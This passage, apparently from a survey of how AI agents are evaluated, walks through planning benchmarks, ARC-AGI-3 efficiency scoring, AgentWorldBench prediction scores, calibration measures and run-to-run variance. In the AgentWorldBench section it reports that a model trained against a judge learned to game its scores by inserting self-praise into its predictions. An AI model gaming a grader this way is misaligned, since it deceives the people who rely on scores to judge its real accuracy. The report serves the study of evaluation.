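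The weakness is that somebody has to choose the subgoals. They all count equally, however hard they are, and an agent that takes a route the annotators didn't foresee gets too little credit. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems so that each had only one sequence of subgoals. Others have since adapted the idea to conversations with users. *CirrusBench* (2026), a benchmark of cloud-service problems, measures the share of subtasks that the agent resolves, and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the agent has met each subgoal. Using a language model as the judge avoids writing matching code for every task, but it is less certain than a formal check.

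Inspection rate describes an agent's behaviour and is not a score to maximise. If every fact is available at the start and nothing happens by chance, an agent that keeps perfect track of the environment doesn't need to inspect it again. A low rate is informative mainly when the same agent keeps breaking rules that an inspection would have revealed.

Another metric, the detection rate, is the share of unsolvable tasks that the agent declares impossible. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 100%, so evaluators also need to count how often an agent declares solvable tasks impossible.

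### The study of 1,800 trials

Researchers used validators to check language models' plans before anyone tested agents this way. PlanBench, a benchmark from 2023, showed that such plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when actions and objects had meaningless names. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better in 2024, but as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recount, it recognised only 27% of the unsolvable Blocksworld problems. By late 2025, GPT-5 matched LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on standard problems.

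The 2026 study extends this work to agents that act, using 50 tasks, ten in each of five domains. Three domains are old planning puzzles: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), carrying balls between rooms with a two-handed robot (Gripper), and moving packages by truck and aeroplane (Logistics). The other two, server loads and hospital beds, are new, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. Each domain has two unsolvable tasks, most of them small modifications of solvable ones. In one Logistics task, the researchers removed the only truck in the destination city. The shortest plans for the 40 solvable tasks range from 2 to 63 actions.

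The models were not given the formal rules. GPT-5 translated the rules into English descriptions, which the researchers checked by hand. In the offline trials, a model read the description and returned either a complete plan or the word "UNSOLVABLE". In the online trials, an agent worked step by step with nine tools. Seven only provided information, such as the current state or the list of possible actions. One executed an action, and one let the agent end the trial by claiming that it had reached the goal or that the task was impossible. A misspelled name only produced an error message, but an action that broke a rule ended the trial immediately, because it might do harm in a real hospital or data centre.

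Four models attempted all 50 tasks offline with each of six prompting strategies (1,200 trials) and online in each of three scaffolds (600 trials). The strategies ranged from simply asking for a plan to chain of thought, in which the model first reasons in writing, and Tree of Thoughts, in which it proposes and scores several partial plans. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion adds a memory of lessons from malformed calls, and Critic has the same model review every action before it is executed.

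| Model | Direct request (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Tree of Thoughts (%) | ReAct, online (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 62.5 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 |

On the 40 solvable tasks, the best offline configuration, GPT-4o with chain of thought, solved 31 (about 78%), and the best online one, GPT-4o in ReAct, solved 16 (40%). Of the failed offline plans, 89% contained an inapplicable action.

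Measuring executability distinguished plans that broke a rule from plans that were legal but missed the goal, both of which the success rate counts simply as failures. When asked directly, Flash-Lite produced executable plans for 45% of the solvable tasks but reached the goal in only 25%, so a fifth of its plans were legal but missed the goal. For GPT-4o with chain of thought, the figures were 80% and 77.5%, so nearly all of its executable plans reached the goal. The length ratio added little in this study, because 83% of the successful offline plans were as short as possible.

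The length of a task's shortest plan was not a good guide to its difficulty either. The best configuration for Logistics solved all eight solvable tasks in that domain, including one that needs 63 actions, but no offline configuration solved a hospital task that needs only six.

Online, the agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. Rule violations ended about two thirds of the trials on solvable tasks. Critic didn't help, perhaps because the reviewing model was given the same history as the acting model and couldn't check the state. Its rejections also used up the call budget, so 15% of its trials on solvable tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

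Of the 360 trials on unsolvable tasks, only 32 (8.9%) ended with a correct declaration that no plan existed. The models made this declaration wrongly in just one of 1,440 trials on solvable tasks, so they were nearly always right when they gave up. The 32 correct declarations somewhat overstate the models' skill, because 13 came from a single Gripper task in which the robot can't pick up anything. The rate is harder to interpret for the online agents, because about nine in ten of their misses ended in a rule violation, which stopped the trial before the agent could conclude that the goal was out of reach. Early stopping does not explain the low rate for the offline models, which recognised that no plan existed in 22 of 240 trials.

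The differences between prompting strategies are less certain than they appear in the table. With chain of thought, GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it failed when asked directly, and failed one that it had solved. If the strategy made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. But the researchers made 20 such comparisons offline, and after they corrected for that number, none was statistically significant. With 40 tasks, only a difference of 25 percentage points or more could have been significant after this correction. The researchers also ran each configuration only once, so the study doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

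Success varied more between models than between strategies or scaffolds. Online, average success rates ranged from 5% to 37% across the four models, but only from 19% to 23% across the three scaffolds. This comparison depends on which models and scaffolds were selected, though. The researchers deliberately picked a cheaper and a more expensive model from each company, while Reflexion and Critic both extend ReAct.

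The models were also old. The GPT-4o versions date from July and August 2024, more than two years before the study came out in October 2026, and Gemini 2.0 is only a little newer. The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning because the prompting strategies were designed for such models. That fairly tests the claims made for those strategies, but it makes the percentages a poor guide to what current agents can do.

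### Why acting need not be harder than planning

The drop from 78% to 40% is remarkable because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting online is no harder a test than planning offline, as long as the agent has enough calls. Their proof builds an online agent around any offline planner. The agent first makes four information calls, for the overview, the objects, the possible actions and the current state. Together, the replies contain everything in the offline description. The agent then runs the planner internally, which uses no calls, and obtains a plan $\pi$. It executes the actions in order and submits.

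Nothing in these environments happens by chance, and both versions start from the same state. Every action that was applicable on paper is therefore applicable in the environment, and the final state is the same. If the planner answers that the task is unsolvable, the agent submits that answer instead. Either way it does at least as well as the planner, provided that

$$4 + |\pi| + 1 \le K$$

where $K$ is the budget of calls. For solvable tasks, the researchers set $K$ to three times $L^*$, with a minimum of 20. With an optimum of 10, the budget is 30, and the 14-action plan from the earlier example needs only 19 calls. Every successful offline plan in the study would have fitted its budget as well.

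The environment therefore did not force the drop, so the cause must be in the agents: what the scaffold shows the model, what the agent looks up, or when it commits to an action. The researchers suspect that the agents commit to actions one by one before they have a complete plan. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by requiring the agents to write out a full plan first. Rare inspection alone can't explain the drop, because offline planners can't inspect anything. Wording may also have contributed, since the online tools present the same facts in different sentences.

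The result also doesn't carry over directly to a terminal or a website, where a forbidden command usually returns an error and the agent can try something else. The researchers acknowledge that such an environment would be easier for online agents. They also recommend putting a validator in front of the environment to catch illegal actions, though it is unclear whether the agents would then recover.

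### How close a reasoning model comes to the optimum

Newer models can handle far longer plans. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning model from their own company, Google DeepMind. They gave it Blocksworld problems in PDDL with one solved example. In each problem, target blocks are buried in towers, and in most problems the model has to dig out several and stack them in a given order.

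Searching for the shortest plan would have been hopeless at this scale, so the researchers designed most of the problems to have an optimum that a formula gives directly. Every block on top of a target takes two actions to clear away, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Every target after the first takes two more, to pick it up and stack it. For a set of targets $T$,

$$C^* = \sum_{b \in T} 2 \cdot \text{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

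where depth is the number of blocks on top of the target. In one of the easiest problems, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other, so the optimum is 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions. VAL checked the plans, and the researchers calculated the optimality gap for the valid ones.

| Problem set | What makes the problems harder | Problems | Valid plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | More towers, taller towers and more targets | 33 | 16 | 16 |
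| Harvest | More towers, with one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| High Towers | Taller towers, with a single target | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Interleaved Harvest | More towers, with two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

According to the study's abstract, the models track the optimum "with near-perfect precision". This is true of the valid plans for Grand Challenge and High Towers. Across all four sets, Gemini 3 Pro produced valid plans for 61 of 174 problems, and 18 of those plans were longer than necessary. The main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for the two Harvest sets, but the rates calculated from the detailed results are 33% and 36%.

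The gap can be misleading on its own. In High Towers, the average gap is zero, although the model failed on 35 of the 48 problems. An average of length ratios that counts failures as zeros would be 0.27. Neither number is a general measure of ability, because the researchers kept making the problems harder until the model failed, and stopping earlier would have raised the success rate.

On Interleaved Harvest the gap is more useful, because it shows inefficiency that a success rate would not. With eight towers, the model took 110 actions when 84 would have been enough, a gap of 0.31. The efficient solution requires switching between towers at the right moments, and Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model uses a simpler method to clear them instead.

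They also conclude that Gemini 3 Pro outperforms conventional planners, but the evidence is only partly convincing. The planner LAMA failed on many problems that Gemini 3 Pro solved, but it was limited to 60 seconds per problem, and the study gives no comparable time for the model. On Interleaved Harvest with eight and ten towers, LAMA found the shortest possible plan and Gemini 3 Pro didn't. With twelve towers, Gemini 3 Pro's plan took 182 actions and LAMA's took 260, while the shortest possible plan took 152.

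Still, a model that can write a valid plan of 619 actions clearly plans better than GPT-4o, whose best configuration solved five of eight Blocksworld tasks with optimal plans of 4 to 14 actions. The two studies used different descriptions and different problems, so they don't measure the size of the improvement. The Gemini problems were all solvable and offline, so they provide no evidence on whether newer models recognise impossible goals or check the state before they act.

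### Measuring efficiency without a known optimum

In some environments, the shortest solution would be an unfair standard even if researchers knew it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, so a first-time player can't be expected to finish a level in as few actions as someone who already knows the rules, who could need very few. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, therefore compares agents with people.

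The metric is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a scaffold for playing such games, gives the official score for a completed level as

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the agent's number of actions and $h$ the human baseline. An unfinished level scores zero. With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 14 gets 0.51, one that takes 20 gets 0.25, and one that takes 100 gets 0.01. The square is there because a plain ratio would still give half marks to an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person.

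Reimplementing this metric from the foundation's own report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), can produce higher scores than the official scorer does. The report's formula puts the cap inside the square, which would allow scores up to 1.32, although its text gives the maximum as 115%. For an agent that needs 9 actions against a baseline of 10, the printed formula gives 1.23 and the official scorer gives 1.15.

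To set the baseline $h$ for a level, ARC Prize has people play each game once, without having seen it before, and takes the median number of actions among those who finish the level. If the number of finishers is even, $h$ is the higher of the two middle values. For difficult levels, the baseline can depend on very few people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that only two of twelve players completed the game sp80, so under this rule the baseline for its last level comes from whichever of the two used more actions.

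Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, level $l$ has weight $l$, and an agent that completes the first $k$ gets

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very fast. If it finishes four of a game's five levels, its score for that game can't exceed 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

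These rules changed once, on 14 April 2026. Until then, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline was the second-best person and the cap was 1.0. The old baseline made luck too important, because one player's lucky early choice could set a standard that others had little chance of matching. ARC Prize estimates that the two changes had a combined effect of about half a point, which is small now but about equal to the best model's score of 0.5% when the benchmark came out.

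By September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% in its standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The agent used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Scores this close to 100% leave little room to separate agents, and scores in the middle of the scale are ambiguous. An agent could get 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and never finishing others. *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions, to separate agents with equal scores. The metric doesn't count reasoning between actions, so an agent can reason for as long as its developer is willing to pay. That is a good reason to publish the cost beside the score, as ARC Prize does.

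Most realistic tasks have neither a formal model nor a group of people who have all attempted them under controlled conditions. For example, nobody has listed every state of a Linux machine with a large code base on it, or knows the shortest sequence of commands that repairs a given bug. Evaluators can still write subgoals by hand or compare the agent with a reference solution, but the reference is only one possible solution, and the agent may find a shorter one. A shorter solution isn't always better, though. An agent that runs the tests before submitting a repair uses more actions than one that doesn't, so it would score worse on a length ratio because it checked its work.

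## Testing what an agent can predict

Agents run tests and inspect files partly to check what their last action did. In theory, an agent that predicts the effects of its actions well needs fewer such checks and makes fewer mistakes. Evaluators can measure this ability without a formal model of the environment, because any recorded trajectory contains each action and what the environment returned. They give a language model the trajectory up to and including a certain action, have it predict the next observation, and compare the prediction with the recorded one. Researchers call a system that makes such predictions a world model. It may be the same model that chooses the agent's actions, or a separate one that imitates the environment.

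### Comparing a prediction with the real observation

The strictest measure is exact match, the share of predictions that are identical to the real text. For $N$ predictions $\hat{o}_i$ and real observations $o_i$, it is

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{o}_i = o_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent that counts failed logins has saved its table and now lists the file. The terminal returns a line with the file's owner, its size of 482 bytes and the time of saving, 10:17. The model predicts the same line with the time 10:16. Exact match counts this as a complete failure, although no sensible agent would act differently because of it.

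Evaluators can avoid this by comparing only selected facts, such as whether the file exists and how big it is. If $\phi_k$ extracts the $k$th of $K$ facts from a text, the score is

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\phi_k(\hat{o}_i) = \phi_k(o_i)]$$

The prediction with the wrong time now gets full marks. But somebody has to write the extraction code for each environment, and mistakes in facts that weren't selected don't count. If the only selected fact is that the file exists, a model that predicts an empty file also gets full marks.

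In rubric judging, a language model compares the prediction with the actual output and rates it. AgentWorldBench, a benchmark that *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) introduced in June 2026, uses this method. Its instructions for terminal tasks require an exact match for anything that the session already determines, such as the contents of a file that the agent wrote earlier. For files and software that existed before the agent started, a plausible answer in the right format is enough, because the model being tested can't predict their contents exactly. The same applies to details such as times and process numbers.

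The judge should therefore accept 10:16. Suppose the agent next opens a settings file for the first time. The model predicts that the file sets dates to month first, but the real file sets them to day first. The prediction is plausible, so the judge shouldn't penalise it either, but an agent that relied on it would enter the failed logins under the wrong dates.

| Prediction | Exact match | Match on selected facts | Judge with these instructions |
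|---|---|---|---|
| Correct listing, but the time is a minute off | Wrong | Right | Right |
| New table is empty instead of 482 bytes | Wrong | Wrong if file size is a selected fact | Wrong |
| Existing settings file has month first instead of day first | Wrong | Wrong if date format is a selected fact | Acceptable |

The lenient rule is reasonable for judging a simulator, which only has to behave like some real machine, but less suitable for judging whether an agent understands the particular machine it is working on.

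### AgentWorldBench

To build the benchmark, the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, ran agents with five models on tasks from nine existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and OSWorld. From the resulting trajectories, it selected 2,170 actions whose results a model has to predict. For the text-based domains, it took the first and last actions of each trajectory and three from the middle, then kept a random half of the whole collection. The first action tests prediction with no history, and the last tests it with the most.

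GPT-5.2 rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria: format, factuality, consistency with earlier turns, realism, and quality, which here means completeness without padding. The score is the average, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Domain | What the model predicts | Share of benchmark (%) | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Replies from tools, such as database records | 13.2 | 70.1 | GPT-5.4 |
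| Search | Search results and the text of web pages | 21.1 | 37.8 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |
| Terminal | Output of commands | 16.3 | 59.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Software engineering | File contents, edits and error messages | 21.8 | 68.5 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |
| Android | Text description of the next screen | 9.2 | 61.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Web | Text description of the next page | 9.2 | 54.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
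| Desktop | Text description of the next screen | 9.2 | 70.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, which was trained specifically to predict observations, has the highest average at 58.7, ahead of GPT-5.4 (58.3) and Claude Opus 4.6 (57.8). The lead is tiny, and the model had an advantage because nine tenths of its reward in the last stage of training came from a judge that applied the same five criteria used for these scores.

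The team also wrote rule-based checks that match selected facts, such as whether the model predicted an error where the real command failed. On these checks, GPT-5.4 scores 72.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 70.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 67.6% and Qwen-AgentWorld-397B 67.1%. The paper's own model, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, is second according to the text but fourth in the detailed results. Its special training helped by both measures, since the model it started from scored only 54.7 with the judge and 60.0% on the rules.

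When trained against a judge, the model also learned to raise its scores without making its predictions more accurate. It inserted self-praise, such as a remark that the operation had completed successfully with every field filled in correctly. The team countered this partly by requiring exact matches where the true output was certain.

Three judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. Some judges were stricter than others, so scores from different judges aren't comparable. Their agreement is reassuring, but it is little evidence of whether the criteria are too lenient, because all three judges used the same ones.

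Newer models have not scored much higher than earlier ones. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the official instructions and judge. It scored 55.8 on Terminal, 65.9 on software engineering, 62.8 on Android and 54.2 on Web, all within a few points of the earlier bests. One reason may be that there is little room for improvement, though nobody knows the highest attainable score. No model can predict today's search results in full, so a score of 38 on Search may be closer to the limit than it looks.

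### Success in a simulation and success on replay

In AgentWorldBench, the model receives the true history before every prediction, so its mistakes can't accumulate. When a world model replaces the environment for a whole task, each prediction builds on earlier ones, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. For example, if an agent deletes a file and the world model loses track of the deletion, the file may reappear ten turns later.

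Long and colleagues measured this with three success rates. An agent first attempts each task in the real environment. It then attempts the task again with a world model supplying every observation, which gives its success rate in the simulation. Finally, the researchers repeat the actions from the simulation in the real environment and check whether they succeed there. Dividing the success rate on replay by the one from the original real attempts gives the consistency ratio:

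$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success on replay}}{\text{success in the real environment}}$$

One study compared two world models in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory. The first was GPT-5.6 Sol or a similar model with a plain description of the environment. The second, Trace2Env, adds notes and examples from earlier trajectories and keeps a record of the current state between turns.

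| Environment | World model | Real (%) | Simulated (%) | Replay (%) | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 100 tasks | Plain description | 93 | 97 | 3 | 0.03 |
| ALFWorld, 100 tasks | Trace2Env | 93 | 88 | 85 | 0.91 |
| ScienceWorld, 40 tasks | Plain description | 85 | 92.5 | 45 | 0.53 |
| ScienceWorld, 40 tasks | Trace2Env | 85 | 87.5 | 60 | 0.71 |

The plainly prompted world model looks better when judged only by success in the simulation. In one ALFWorld trial, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that the game doesn't accept. The world model predicted that the box would be in place, so the agent carried on and the task counted as solved. When the commands were replayed in the actual game, the box never left the agent's hands. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent then found the command that works.

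This example may also explain why the replay rate is as low as 3%. Most ALFWorld tasks end with putting an object somewhere, so one misunderstood command could ruin nearly all of them, even if the other predictions were good. The replay rate measures whether the simulation misled the agent, but not how many predictions were wrong. The ScienceWorld result is much less certain than the ALFWorld one, because the difference between 45% and 60% is only six tasks.

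Replay has other limitations. It repeats a fixed list of actions, while a real agent would notice an unexpected reply and might recover. In an environment with chance events, a good list of actions can fail through bad luck. The ratio compares averages, so it could be close to 1 even if the agent solved different tasks in the simulation than in reality. If the agent never tries an action, replay doesn't test whether the world model would have predicted its effect.

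### WorldTest and AutumnBench

Predictions about recorded trajectories can test an agent only on what occurred in them. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a two-phase protocol meant to test whether an agent has learned how an environment works in general, for example whether it can reach a certain state or notice that a rule has changed. In the first phase, the agent explores an environment without a goal or score. It can reset the environment as often as it likes and decides when to move on. It knows what kind of test will follow, but not the details.

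In the second phase, the agent acts in a modified version of the environment with an explicit goal. Formally, the protocol applies a function

$$\tau(\mathcal{M}, \xi) = (\mathcal{M}', R, H)$$

to the original environment $\mathcal{M}$ and the details of the task $\xi$, such as when a rule will change. The result is a new environment $\mathcal{M}'$, a scoring rule $R$ and a number of steps $H$. Only the agent's behaviour counts, so the same test works for people, language models and other programs, however they represent what they have learned.

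AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, 129 in total. Coloured cells move, grow or react according to hidden rules, and 17 of the worlds involve chance. The agent can press an arrow key, click on a cell or wait.

| Task | What the agent does | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watches a recording with part of the grid hidden, then picks what belongs in the hidden part of the last frame from six options | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
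| Change detection | Acts in a world where one rule changes at some point, then names the first frame that shows the change | 1 for that frame or the one before it, 0 for anything earlier, partial credit for anything later |
| Planning | Brings part of the grid into a target pattern, without being able to reset | 1 if it succeeds, otherwise 0 |

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people, who each attempted five tasks. They also tested five models, with one attempt per task, and later added Claude Opus 4.6 to see whether the benchmark was still difficult.

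| Model | Overall (%) | Masked-frame prediction (%) | Change detection (%) | Planning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.6 | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9 | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |

These scores look even lower next to random baselines. Random guessing gets 16.7% on masked-frame prediction. On planning, an agent that pressed random keys for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time on average, more often than any of the five original models. The comparison is a little unfair because the models could give up early, but it shows that many of the planning tasks can be solved without understanding the rules.

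Change detection also gives credit for very little. If the change first shows at frame $t^*$ and the agent names a later frame $t$, its score is

$$\frac{1.377}{1 - x e^{-x}} - 1.178, \qquad x = \frac{t}{t^*}$$

An agent that names a frame twice as late as the right one scores 0.71, and no late answer scores below about 0.20. Random actions trigger the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases on average. An agent that acted at random and always named the last frame would therefore score at least 16%, higher than three of the six models.

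The human score of 90.2% doesn't describe a typical participant. Twenty people attempted each task, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores to filter out people who made little effort. If only five of the 20 solved a planning task, the human score for that task is still 1. The models had one attempt each, with no such selection. People probably did much better than these models, but the published data exaggerate the gap.

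The gap may also have shrunk, since Claude Opus 4.6 is well behind the leading models of December 2026. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3, where players also have to discover the rules, rose steeply within months.

A low score on AutumnBench can come from poor exploration or from drawing the wrong conclusions. Warrier and colleagues tried to separate these causes by counting how many of a world's rules took effect during exploration. The average share was 92.5% for people and between 69% and 83% for the five original models. The models had encountered most of the rules, so poor exploration alone probably doesn't explain their scores.

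The models also rarely waited or reset. These actions made up 25% of people's distinct actions but less than 7% of any model's. In one world, Claude Sonnet 4 pressed the arrow keys and concluded that they moved a blue cell in odd directions. It tried a "step" command to see whether anything changed by itself and noted no visible effect, but it recorded no attempt at the waiting action in its notes from this phase. In the test recording, the cell moved while the player waited.

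### Scoring probabilities

When outcomes depend partly on chance, even a perfect world model can't predict every observation, but it can assign a probability to each possible outcome. The benchmarks above don't measure how accurate those probabilities are. In AgentWorldBench, for example, the model returns a single prediction, and a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded one.

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If a model gives event $i$ a probability $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is the average squared error:

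$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Calibration error measures something narrower: whether events that the model calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Evaluators sort the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities, compare the average forecast $\bar{p}_b$ in each group with the share of events that happened $\bar{y}_b$, and weight the differences by group size $n_b$:

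$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Suppose two models forecast whether each of ten commands will run without an error, and five of the commands do. Model A gives five commands a probability of 0.9, and four of these work. It gives the other five 0.3, and one of these works. Model B gives every command 0.5.

| Model | Forecasts and outcomes | Brier score | Calibration error |
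|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 for five commands, of which four work; 0.3 for five, of which one works | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 for ten commands, of which five work | 0.25 | 0 |

For model A, each group has a total squared error of 0.85. In the first group, the four successes contribute 0.01 each and the failure contributes 0.81. Dividing the total of 1.70 by the ten forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.17. In both groups, the forecast differs from the success rate by 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.1. Model B has perfect calibration, but its forecasts don't distinguish good commands from bad ones, so they are useless for choosing what to do. Calibration error should therefore be reported with the Brier score or another measure that rewards telling outcomes apart.

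Calibration error also depends on how evaluators group forecasts, because forecasts that are too high can cancel out forecasts that are too low within a group. In small samples, the error is rarely zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, if ten independent events each have a 50% chance of happening, exactly five of them will happen only about a quarter of the time.

Both measures need events with a clear outcome, such as whether a command fails or a test passes. They leave out events that nobody thought to include, and a wrong forecast about a trivial warning counts as much as one about deleting a database. The same formulas apply when an agent estimates its own chance of finishing a task, though that is a different ability from predicting what a single command will do.

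### Does better prediction lead to better action?

Several research groups now train agents to predict observations in the hope that this will also improve how they act. After the Qwen Team trained a 35-billion-parameter model this way, its scores rose on all seven agent benchmarks tested, including from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The share of explicit predictions in its reasoning that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the untrained model repeatedly changed a mail server's routing settings and ran out of time. The trained model predicted that the server would reject the address before checking those settings, changed the list of valid addresses instead, and solved the task.

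This comparison can't show that the predictions caused the improvement, because the training may have changed other things too. Che, Yan and colleagues tested this with controls in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026). They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, changing only the reward. The first copy was rewarded for predicting the true next observation. The second was rewarded for matching a real observation from a different point in the training data, so it learned to predict the wrong thing. The third was rewarded by coin flip.

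The table shows the results for ALFWorld when the agent can choose from a list of permitted actions. The researchers ran 64 attempts at every task.

| Reward in training | Correct predictions (%) | Success in a single attempt (%) | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 |
| True next observation | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 |
| Wrong observation | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 |
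| Coin flip | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 |

After training on wrong observations, the model made much worse predictions than it did with no training, yet it kept almost 90% of the improvement in single-attempt success rate. Even the coin flip produced nearly three quarters of that improvement. Correct observations gave the best single-attempt success rate, but it was less than three points higher than with wrong ones.

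Without the list of permitted actions, the correct-observation model did worst of the three. It solved 52.9% of ALFWorld tasks at least once, compared with 70.8% for the wrong-observation model and 74.1% for the coin-flip model. The order was the same in ScienceWorld, but the differences there were only a few tasks out of 200.

All three kinds of training made the model less likely to repeat itself and more likely to produce actions the game could execute. With the list, the share of steps that failed to execute fell from 63% to between 14% and 20%. For a model that fails so often, these improvements could easily outweigh anything it learns about the environment. A stronger model, which rarely makes such mistakes, might benefit more from accurate predictions.

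A model that learned to give wrong answers to prediction questions may have picked up a habit for that type of question while still using its understanding of the game to choose actions. Che and colleagues also cite a controlled study on Rubik's cubes in which better prediction of the cube's state was associated with larger gains from later training. Their audit therefore shows that a higher task score after prediction training is poor evidence that better prediction was the cause, but not that prediction is useless for acting. The same doubt applies to the Qwen Team's results, which lack these controls.

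Across the six models with AutumnBench scores, the rank correlation between those scores and SWE-bench Verified results is 0.89. But newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, so scores on the two benchmarks can rise together even if neither of the abilities they test depends on the other.

Warrier and colleagues gave one agent in AutumnBench the actual program behind each world, so it could accurately simulate any action before taking it. It still scored well below people on all three kinds of task. In planning tasks, it could search only ten steps ahead, and in change-detection tasks, it tried random actions, which might never trigger the altered rule.

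## Experiments that repeat a run unchanged

Evaluators need to know how much a score varies between runs of the same configuration before they can credit a higher score to a new model or scaffold. The direct way to measure this is to repeat the run many times, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks.

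They tested three models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one its developers recommend. They repeated each of the twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 trials.

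| Model | Scaffold | Success at recommended temperature (%, mean ± standard deviation) | Success at temperature zero (%, mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
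| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs of each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That range would widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of spread. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical here, two runs of the same agent will differ by two points or more about a third of the time, so a two-point improvement based on one run of each agent could easily be chance.

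An agent can also solve different tasks in each run while its overall success rate barely changes. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early coding scaffold, reported six runs with GPT-4 on the same 300 software repair tasks. The success rate stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run.

### Why temperature zero does not give identical runs

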